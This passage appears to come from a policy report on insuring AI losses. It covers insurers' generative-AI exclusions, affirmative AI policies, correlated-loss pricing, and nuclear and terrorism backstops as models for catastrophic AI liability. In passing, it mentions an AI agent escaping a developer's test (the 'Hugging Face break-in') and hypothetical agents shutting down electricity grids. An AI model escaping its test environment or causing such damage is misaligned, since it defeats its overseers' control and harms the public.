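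For the CG 40 47 exclusion to apply, the loss only has to arise out of generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply even though people did the rest of the job. The exclusion would also remove the garden centre's cover for the burnt workshop. It would have made no difference to a case like Moffatt's, because ordinary CGL insurance does not cover a purely financial loss such as an air fare.

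It is unclear how many insurers use the forms. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, said in July that he did not know, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to 31 July, 2,369 of them already in force. An insurer that files one form in 49 states adds 49 records, so these figures do not show how many insurers or policies are involved. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed for AI exclusions. They include Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG, which had all filed by April, according to Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026).

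Filing an exclusion gives an insurer the option to use it, and AIG says it has no current plans to do so. Regulators seldom reject these filings. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", reports that regulators approved just over 41% of filings in the first months of 2026 and rejected fewer than 1%. CSIS cites a news report that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests. Both could be right if many of the filings behind the 41% figure were still awaiting a decision.

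About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed apply to umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a loss exceeds the limit of an ordinary policy. A business could therefore keep its first $1 million of cover for AI accidents and lose the next $10 million.

W.R. Berkley, another large insurer, has written a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers' insurance, fiduciary liability insurance, and errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. It removes cover for "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone. CSIS objects that a claimant could leave the defendant uninsured merely by mentioning AI. But claimants usually want the insurer to pay, so a well-advised claimant would leave AI out of the complaint if possible. That would make it even harder to find out how often AI causes losses.

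Insurers may adopt the exclusions more slowly than the filings suggest. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions could make policies less attractive and some insurers may prefer to cover AI for an extra premium. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warns that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). But Verisk confirmed in July that it was also working on exclusions for AI agents.

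### Who has borne the losses so far

Insurers began to exclude AI before it had cost them much. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, but it is not among the top 20 categories in insurance claims. Allianz, a German insurer, believes the true losses are larger than claims data show. Insurers often record AI losses as cyber or product liability claims, and companies may not know that an employee used an AI tool.

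*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Ordinary deployers barely appear in the data yet, while deepfakes and copyright disputes are more prominent. A deepfake usually harms the person it deceives or depicts. The engineering firm Arup, for example, lost $25 million to fraudsters who used AI to imitate its executives. Copyright holders often sue developers, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The early losses have therefore probably fallen mainly on third parties and developers, while the new exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI.

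Deployers' losses may be rising. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that American lawsuits over generative AI passed 700 by 2025, up 978% since 2021, which implies a starting point of only about 65. It also says that companies using other firms' AI tools carry most of the risk, but this describes their exposure rather than what they have paid.

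The size of the losses is as hard to predict as their number. False or fabricated AI content cost Air Canada about 800 Canadian dollars and Arup $25 million, so an insurer that sets a premium from an average of such cases is mostly guessing.

### Policies that name AI

A few insurers sell affirmative cover, which names AI losses as insured. The policies differ most in what triggers a payment.

Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, insures an AI system's performance. The insurer and the customer agree on a target for accuracy or errors, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool that it has insured. Suppose the garden centre's policy guarantees that at least 98% of the chatbot's answers are correct. If accuracy falls to 93% after an update, the insurer pays even if nobody sues. But if the advice about the heater is the only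 mistake in 10,000 answers, accuracy is 99.99%, and the policy pays nothing towards the workshop.

Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026, covers legal claims against the customer, including claims over injuries, damaged property, copyright and financial losses from wrong answers, so it would suit the garden centre better. The policy is meant for medium-sized and large companies that use other firms' AI. Testudo did not plan to insure developers or companies that customise models, and it promised not to require long, intrusive audits.

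Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of the Lloyd's insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital, covers underperformance, false answers and regulatory violations, with a limit of $25 million per customer. AIUC offers up to $50 million and requires customers to meet its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. Outside evaluators check compliance every quarter. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a named AIUC customer in February 2026.

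AXA XL's approach is almost the opposite of Testudo's. Its AI amendment to a cyber policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use services such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an insurer can check a model's data and testing more easily when the customer controls the model. This restriction makes sense for the insurer, but it excludes most small businesses.

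Rosanes notes that none of the AI policies available to contractors in August was "admitted", meaning approved by state regulators. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber losses from CGL policies. Since June, CFC, a specialist insurer, has included explicit AI cover in seven types of policy, so the gap in AI cover may be narrowing.

### Insurance for OpenAI and Anthropic

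The largest developers need far more cover than these policies offer. According to a Financial Times report from October 2025, cited by CSIS, OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks. That is at most a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement. Less is known about Anthropic's insurance, but the company reportedly used its own money for that settlement and considered using investors' money for future settlements.

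Both companies have reportedly explored setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. If OpenAI puts $500 million into a captive that pays a $500 million claim, OpenAI's owners still bear the whole loss, unless the captive has bought its own insurance. A captive can help victims by keeping money available for them. It also leaves the developer with a strong reason to be careful, but it gives no outsider the power to demand better safety.

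Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon says the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity to cover developers of the most advanced models. He worries most that one mistake by an AI provider could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

### Why a shared model makes insurance expensive

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies of $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss in any year. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $3.1 million, so claims usually fall between $7 million and $13 million.

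Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same model, and a single flaw would cause all their losses. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but each year there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of $1 billion in claims. The insurer has to keep enough money to pay the $1 billion, and investors want a return on that money. The table assumes they want 8% a year and the insurer has no other business.

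| | Independent losses | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10m | $10m |
| Standard deviation | $3.1m | $99.5m |
| Money needed to pay all claims in 999 years out of 1,000 | $21m | $1,000m |
| Yearly return on the money beyond expected claims | $0.9m | $79.2m |
| Break-even premium per policy | About $10,900 | $89,200 |

Each customer faces the same risk in both cases, but the premium is eight times as high when the losses are linked. Few businesses would pay $89,200 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000.

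The actual risk lies between these extremes. A model that gives bad advice about heaters could cause fires at many shops, but it would seldom harm the law firms that use it. A large insurer can also combine AI with unrelated risks, such as hurricanes, so it needs to hold less extra money. But Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so linked losses are a serious possibility.

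They recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the model provider, at least for now. This would make AI policies cheaper and easier to sell. But the policies would then omit the losses that deployers can do least to prevent, because deployers have less control over a provider's model than over their own systems. The exclusion would also be hard to apply without detailed logs, because the insurer would have to trace each mistake to its source.

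### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Supporters of AI insurance hope it will prevent accidents as well as pay for them. Insurers have done this before. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the fire risks of electrical equipment, and its mark became a test of whether a product was insurable.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out several conditions for insurance to reduce harm from AI. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's safety measures prevent more harm than moral hazard adds. Suppose a company becomes careless once it is insured, which adds $100,000 a year to the harm it can expect to cause. If the insurer's inspections prevent $250,000 of harm a year, the public is $150,000 better off, but if the insurer only sends a questionnaire that prevents $30,000, the public is $70,000 worse off.

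Insurance can help most when a company would otherwise take too little care, for example because it could not pay the damages it might owe, is overconfident or is racing its competitors. Trout expects less benefit for small risks and for products that harm their own buyers, because market pressure already discourages those. Insurance could help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, and Trout finds many of the conditions needed for this among developers of the most advanced AI.

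An insurer also needs a financial reason to fund safety research. Suppose a project costs $5 million and would save AI insurers $20 million in claims. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save only $2 million, so it would not pay for the project, but an insurer with the whole market would. Trout therefore favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, for a few major developers. A mutual's members would have a reason to watch one another, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. But they might also agree on lax standards, especially if strict ones would delay all their products.

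### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, and its record is discouraging. In a 2025 study discussed by CSIS, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers largely failed to regulate security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks.

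Cyber insurance has not compensated businesses very well either. For those that have it, it covers only 28% of the losses from an average breach, according to Trout and colleagues. They attribute this partly to insurers' reluctance to share data and agree on clear wording. They also point to improvements, such as a common requirement for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. They think insurers could have spread this precaution earlier and softened the surge in ransomware that raised premiums in 2020 and 2021.

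Medical malpractice insurance is a better model. Insurers' records of claims against anaesthetists helped researchers develop new safety measures, which reduced both deaths and premiums. AI insurers' records could help in the same way, because a record of wrong answers is less useful to criminals than a list of security holes and so easier to share. But AI changes much faster than anaesthesia, so claims from even a year ago may be a poor guide to current models.

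Standard cyber precautions may not be enough for AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, says these precautions did not help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Regular tests of the AI system, like those AIUC requires, are more promising, but it is too early to tell whether they reduce losses.

### Should AI insurance be compulsory?

Compulsory insurance could protect victims when the liable company cannot pay. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares it with compulsory car insurance and argues that premiums tied to safety standards would also encourage developers to be careful.

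Trout prefers a narrow requirement for major developers to insure against catastrophes, and would not let them use pure captives. Otherwise, a developer could satisfy the law by insuring itself and avoid outside scrutiny. A broader requirement covering routine accidents could help victims, but Trout thinks it would do less for safety.

Insurers may be unwilling to sell the required cover. If the law demanded $1 billion of insurance from a developer that could buy only $300 million, the requirement would amount to a ban. It would also give insurers great power over which models reach the market. Trout proposes helping a specialised insurer form, but that insurer would still need money from its members, investors or the state.

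A requirement that deployers carry AI liability insurance would be easier to meet if the required coverage limit were modest, such as $1 million. The law would also need to forbid exclusions like CG 40 47, since a deployer could otherwise comply by buying a policy that excludes AI and would pay the victim nothing.

### The CSIS diagnosis and proposals

CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI in American business, and that they regulate by withdrawing cover. It says they are withdrawing mainly because they cannot see which models their customers use, for what purposes or with what safeguards. Insurers therefore cannot tell careful customers from careless ones, and the riskiest businesses have the strongest reason to buy cover.

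Allen makes four proposals:

1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology should run a database of AI incidents. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, while the law would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
2. State insurance commissioners should agree on how broad exclusions may be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI.
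3. Congress should prepare public support for catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb.
4. Governments should license independent organisations to verify AI systems, and speed up work on the standards they use.

The incident database has the broadest support. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers will regulate AI well, also want standardised incident data. The database would cost little, but companies would have to trust that claimants could not use their reports in court.

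The deadline would help buyers most directly. Lloyd's of London introduced a similar rule in 2019, requiring insurers in its market to say whether each policy covered cyber risks. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, but their customers would at least know they needed other cover.

Licensed verifiers would address the information problem, and Connecticut has authorised up to five in a pilot from July 2027. But Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea and sponsored California's SB 813, also funded Allen's research. Gabriel Weil, who proposed punitive damages for uninsurable risks, shares the California committee's worry that verifiers would be lenient, and compares them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that states would license the verifiers and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check, but the verifiers would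 still depend on developers' fees. Insurers would be better customers for verification, because they lose money if it is wrong.

CSIS probably overstates how much exclusions will slow the use of AI. It argues that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited. That may be true when customers or lenders demand proof of insurance. But Hinton reports that many companies have lost AI cover without knowing it, and exclusions cannot deter companies that don't know about them. CSIS also relies on a table of 14 AI risks and eight types of insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. But a business needs only one policy to cover each risk, so most of those exclusions do not by themselves leave it uninsured.

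The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect fears about AI's insurability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and predict that a separate market will develop, as one did for cyber risks. Their view is plausible for ordinary accidents at single companies, but much less convincing for linked losses, because more claims data would help insurers estimate those losses but would not make them independent.

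### Where the excluded losses go

When insurers exclude AI losses, the losses fall first on deployers, whose contracts seldom let them recover much from developers. If a deployer cannot pay, the victim bears the loss, unless the law makes the developer liable for the deployer's share.

Suppose the fire at the neighbour's workshop causes $800,000 of damage, and the garden centre has $200,000 in assets and a $1 million CGL policy. The customer is not at fault, and no contract shifts the loss between the companies. If the developer is also liable, the court assigns 60% of the fault to the garden centre and 40% to the developer.

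| Situation | Garden centre bears | Its insurer bears | Developer bears | Neighbour bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy covers AI, proportionate liability | $0 | $480,000 | $320,000 | $0 |
| Policy excludes AI, proportionate liability | $200,000 | $0 | $320,000 | $280,000 |
| Policy excludes AI, joint and several liability | $200,000 | $0 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Policy covers AI, only the garden centre liable | $0 | $800,000 | $0 | $0 |
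| Policy excludes AI, only the garden centre liable | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $600,000 |

The exclusion gives the garden centre a reason to be careful, provided it knows about the exclusion, but the reason may be too weak. Suppose that only the garden centre is liable, and that a $5,000 review of the chatbot's safety advice would cut the yearly chance of the fire by one percentage point, preventing $8,000 of expected damage. With silent cover, the review saves the garden centre nothing, because the insurer pays and does not ask about reviews. With an exclusion, it saves 1% of $200,000, or $2,000, so the garden centre still skips it. An insurer that covered the fire and checked for the review could offer a discount of up to $8,000, and the garden centre would have the review done.

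## Nuclear liability law and the state as insurer of last resort

Some accidents could cost more than any private insurer can pay. American nuclear power companies faced this problem in the 1950s, when insurers would sell only $60 million of cover. Electricity companies and reactor builders wanted a limit on their liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to set one and to make sure that money would be available for victims. It has since extended the Act several times, most recently to the end of 2065. Some researchers see the Act as a model for AI.

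### How the Price-Anderson Act divides a loss

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out how the Act works for large reactors:

1. The owner of each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers offer.
2. If harm to the public exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This raises about $15 billion.
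3. If the money is still too little, each owner can owe a surcharge of 5%, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress decides whether to pay more.

Owners pay the $15 billion only after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so paying in full would take seven years. If an owner cannot pay on time, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can guarantee the payment and take a claim on the plant in return. When losses may exceed the liability limit, a court must approve a plan before insurers and owners pay out more than 15% of that limit, so that early claimants do not use up the money.

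The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* commits Congress to "full and prompt compensation" for losses above the liability limit. The President must propose a plan within 90 days of a court's finding that the loss may exceed the limit, and Congress may tax reactor owners to pay for it. But the law sets no money aside, and one Congress cannot force a later one to spend. If an accident at a single reactor caused $50 billion of harm, the industry would pay $16.3 billion, and payment of the other $33.7 billion would depend on a vote in Congress.

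Trout and colleagues describe the top layer as the government's, which fits the early years better. Under the original Act, the government promised $500 million on top of the $60 million from insurers. From 1975 the federal share shrank as the industry's own fund grew, and it disappeared for large reactors in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021, *The Price-Anderson Act*). A state backstop for AI could also shrink as an industry fund grows.

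### When a supplier is at fault

Suppose a faulty valve causes a radiation leak. Under ordinary product liability law, people living nearby could make the valve's manufacturer pay. Under Price-Anderson, the reactor's owner takes on all liability to the public, whoever was at fault. Lawyers call this "channelling". In the United States, it works through insurance that covers anyone liable for the accident, including the valve manufacturer. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), an industry body, calls this the "omnibus" feature. Many other countries go further and let victims sue only the operator.

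Channelling liability to a reactor's owner spares victims from having to work out which supplier caused an accident, and spares suppliers from having to buy separate cover for it. But a valve manufacturer then has little reason to fear paying damages to the public, so the owner has to check the valves. It can do so because it employs engineers and chooses its suppliers. This resembles Calabresi and Melamed's advice to put a loss on the party that can most easily find whoever could prevent it most cheaply and persuade them to act.

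After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences. It cannot argue that it took reasonable care or that the victim was careless, and it cannot object that a claim is too late if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. The statute allows the NRC to demand these waivers but does not require it to. However, the standard insurance and indemnity forms in the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) include them. The result is close to strict liability. The owner can still argue that a victim failed to limit the damage, and victims must prove that radiation made them ill, which is difficult for a cancer that appears 20 years later.

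### Three Mile Island and the value of the cap

The largest test of the Act came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says that insurance cover was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Insurers advanced evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

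The insurers spent about $71 million in all, $42 million on compensation and $29 million on expenses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. The first layer of insurance covered everything, and no American accident has reached the second. So the Act has a good record of providing quick help after a modest accident, but nobody knows how well the second layer's shared payments would work.

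The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of harm to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American nuclear industry would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident, so victims would depend on Congress for at least $42 billion.

The liability cap is a subsidy because nuclear plant owners do not have to insure against the part of a loss above it. Benjamin Zycher denied this in 1992, arguing that no accident had ever required payments above the cap. The economist Anthony Heyes replied in the magazine Regulation (2002) that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would gain whether or not he crashed. Estimates of the subsidy's size vary greatly.

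| Estimate | Method | Yearly subsidy per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, 1990 | Extrapolates from the premiums insurers charge for smaller losses | Up to $33 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, 1998 | Corrects an error in the 1990 estimate | About a tenth as much |
| Congressional Budget Office | Multiplies the chance of an accident by its cost | About $600,000 |

Heyes calls the first two estimates, including his own, unreliable because they assume that insurers know the true risk. The third, from the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, assumes that a $500 billion accident happens three times in 100 million years, but those figures imply a yearly cost of $15,000, not $600,000. The office warns that its estimate is imprecise, but adds that even a subsidy ten times as large would be worth only about 1% of the cost of nuclear electricity.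 If decades of engineering studies leave this much doubt about reactors, estimates for AI will be far less reliable.

### Strict, limited and exclusive liability for AI developers

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would apply similar rules to developers of the most advanced models. They would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these by the size of the loss, the type of failure or the infrastructure affected. Liability would be:

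- strict, so the developer pays even if it was careful
- limited, so there is a maximum that it can owe
- exclusive, so victims cannot claim from deployers or users instead

Developers would have to carry insurance for this liability. One reason is the judgment-proof problem. Another is that the developers that most underestimate the danger may also be the ones that move fastest and succeed. A premium turns a distant risk, which an overconfident developer can ignore, into a bill it has to pay now.

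Trout expects insurers to pool their money, as they do in American Nuclear Insurers. That pool is the only seller of nuclear liability cover, and it sends engineers to inspect plants. The nuclear industry also polices itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute once showed a utility's board and the NRC the warnings it had given and the utility had ignored, which led to the removal of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer. A similar body for AI would need the same kind of access to its members' secrets, and developers may be reluctant to give their competitors that much power.

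Price-Anderson puts liability on the company that runs the reactor and protects the company that designed it. Trout's proposal does the reverse for AI, putting liability on the developer and protecting the companies that deploy the system. The argument is that deployers can do less to prevent harm as AI acts more independently, and that developers know much more about their models. This is convincing for an agent that escapes from a developer's own test, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

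Exclusive liability is less convincing if an electricity company connects an AI agent to its grid controls without fitting a manual override. The company might not have to pay for a blackout that it could have stopped with a switch. Trout and colleagues note that the liable party can usually still recover money from others at fault under such rules. An AI law should keep that right, because it preserves the electricity company's reason to fit the switch.

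### A government insurer that charges for risk

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government insurance programme for losses too large for private insurers. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the risk of disaster, and the government would cover the resulting liability. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million.

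Nuclear operators' fees for federal cover never depended on how well they ran their reactors. The statute sets the fees at $30 a year per 1,000 kilowatts of heat output, before any reductions, so the owner of a typical reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would pay $90,000 a year.

To estimate the risk from AI, Trout would survey experts every year, including developers, who know the most about their models but want low fees. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honest answers. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer, and an answer scores higher if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 40% of experts put the chance of a disaster above 1 in 1,000, but the group expected only 25% to do so. Those experts score the natural logarithm of 40/25, or 0.47. The other 60%, whose answer was less common than the predicted 75%,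 score the natural logarithm of 60/75, or −0.22.

People who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so an honest answer is the one most likely to prove more common than the group predicted. This works only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest. Trout would therefore have independent experts outnumber developers, and might leave out a developer's own answers when setting its fee. But the method cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. Heyes calls the problem with nuclear premiums "symmetric ignorance", a term that applies at least as well to AI.

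Another weakness of the proposed fee is that Trout suggests basing it on the computing power used in training, with survey questions about models of a given size. A developer that spent $30 million on better controls would then pay the same as a careless competitor with an equally large model, much as the owner of a well-run reactor pays the same as the owner of a badly run one. To distinguish between developers, the survey would also need questions about each one's safeguards.

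Part of the fees would go to safety research through a formula that favours projects with several backers. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If four developers each give $1 million to a project, it receives $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. The government adds nothing if a single developer gives $4 million. The formula counters each developer's temptation to let others pay for research that benefits them all, although developers could cheat by secretly funding one another's projects.

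Trout prefers fees to Weil's punitive damages partly because courts would estimate the risk inconsistently, and developers might find it cheaper to hire better lawyers than to improve safety. Fees can also be charged before any accident, whereas punitive damages have to follow an accident smaller than the catastrophe they are meant to deter. Both systems could give developers a reason to make human extinction less likely, though neither could compensate anyone for it.

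### How far AI resembles nuclear power

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear power as the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of AI disasters can seem unclear.

The nuclear pool works because an accident at one reactor leaves the owners of the others able to pay. A flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of customers at once, and only a few large developers could share the bill. The owners of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor, but five developers would have to pay $3 billion each to raise the same amount. If customers stopped using AI after a disaster, all five would lose revenue just as they had to pay. Nuclear power has a milder form of this problem, as when Japan shut down its other reactors after Fukushima.

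Engineers can trace how a broken pump leads to a meltdown and estimate the chance of each step, but nobody can yet do this for an AI agent that finds an unexpected way out of a test. Congress also had little accident data when it passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, so the lack of data is a better reason to revise a scheme's fees and limits often than to go without one. Deciding what caused a loss may be harder. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". A radiation leak leaves measurable traces, whereas a blackout might result from an AI agent, an old transformer and a storm together.

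Every nuclear reactor has a known owner, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a licence to an owner without insurance. Regulators lack this control over open-weight AI models, because anyone can run a copy and the developer may be abroad. Charging a fee for each training run helps, since the developer pays before it releases the model and loses control of the copies. But the American government could not easily collect that fee from a Chinese developer. The government would then have to either cover harm from the model without having charged for the risk or leave the victims uncompensated.

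### Terrorism insurance and a backstop for cyberattacks

The United States also has a Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP), which Congress created in 2002. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began excluding terrorism from their policies. Many bank loans required this cover, so the exclusions halted construction projects and grounded airlines. InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains that commercial insurers must now offer terrorism cover, though customers need not buy it, and that the Treasury pays part of the losses.

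The Treasury pays only if an attack counts as terrorism and insurers' total losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the Treasury pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $1.2 billion of losses would bear $400 million and the Treasury $800 million. The programme stops paying once losses reach $100 billion in a year. The Treasury can, and sometimes must, recover its money afterwards through surcharges on commercial insurance policies.

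| | Price-Anderson, large reactors | TRIP | Trout's government programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harm to the public from a nuclear accident | A certified act of terrorism with large insured losses | An AI disaster too large for private insurance |
| Who pays before the state | The site's insurer, then all reactor owners | Each insurer, up to its own threshold | The developer's insurer |
| State's share | Whatever Congress votes for | 80% above each insurer's threshold | The uninsurable part |
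| How the state recovers its costs | Possibly a tax on reactor owners | Surcharges after an attack | Fees before any disaster |

Trout and colleagues call the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP) a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. The program's surcharges recover some of the money, but they apply to careful and careless businesses alike and are imposed only after an attack, too late to prevent it.

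Even so, the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP) from the end of 2027 to 2034 (Carrier Management, 2026). The House bill would also raise the minimum loss for certifying an attack from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). Its sponsor, Congressman Flood, says TRIP has never had to pay a claim (Office of Congressman Flood, *House Passes Congressman Flood's Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill*, 2026).

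When the programme lapsed briefly in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had already filed took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. Insurers have also filed many AI exclusions, so cover for AI could disappear just as quickly after a disaster.

In 2022 the US Treasury asked for comments on a programme for catastrophic cyberattacks similar to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP). It left open which incidents would trigger payments, how insurers and the state would share losses, and how the state would recover its costs. For AI, the trigger is the most important of these questions. TRIP covers only acts meant to coerce the public or influence the government, so it would not pay if an AI agent disabled hospitals by mistake. A trigger based on the size of the loss would not depend on intent.

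### One $50 billion loss in three layers

Suppose an AI agent shuts down electricity grids and causes $50 billion of harm. Its developer has $5 billion in assets and $300 million of insurance, and nobody else is at fault. A three-layer scheme could work like this:

1. The developer's compulsory insurance pays the first $1 billion.
2. Five large developers, including the one responsible, pay up to $3 billion each, or $15 billion together.
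3. The state pays the next $24 billion, which brings the total to a cap of $40 billion.

| Who pays | Without the scheme | With the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's insurer | $0.3bn | $1bn |
| The responsible developer | $5bn | $3bn |
| The other four developers | $0 | $12bn |
| The state, under the scheme | $0 | $24bn |
| Victims, or taxpayers through disaster relief | $44.7bn | $10bn |

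Without the scheme, victims can collect only $5.3 billion, even though the law puts no limit on the developer's liability. Trout therefore answers the objection that a cap subsidises dangerous behaviour by pointing out that insolvency already acts as a cap. Trout is right about compensation, but the table also supports the objection, because the responsible developer pays $2 billion less under the scheme.

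The effect on safety depends on how insurers and the state set their charges. Suppose the developer could spend $20 million a year on controls that cut the annual chance of this disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. These controls would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year.

| Rule | What the controls save the developer each year | Does it buy them? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited strict liability, with a premium that reflects risk | $5.3m | No |
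| Three layers, with the same charges for every developer | $3m | No |
| Three layers, with a premium and state fee that reflect risk | $28m | Yes |

In the last row, the developer saves $3 million on its expected share of the pool, $1 million on its premium and $24 million on its fee to the state. The other four developers would together save $12 million in expected payments, so they would also have a reason to press for the controls.

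The reply about insolvency fails for a developer rich enough to pay for the whole disaster. For one with $100 billion in assets, the controls would save $50 million under unlimited liability but only $3 million under the scheme with flat charges. Trout therefore wants a cap well above what developers could pay themselves. The scheme could also make the responsible developer contribute more than the others, up to everything it owns.

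Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only reduce the amount of AI development. The $200 billion figure is not based on a calculation. In Shavell's model, less activity is the right result when the activity does society more harm than good, but Trout argues that AI's wider benefits justify keeping insurance affordable.

Taxpayers already carry much of this risk, because no government can credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help. Taxpayers currently receive nothing for carrying it. In the example, a fee that reflected the state's expected cost would be $48 million a year without the controls and $24 million with them. Victims would still bear the last $10 billion of losses unless the legislature voted to pay it.
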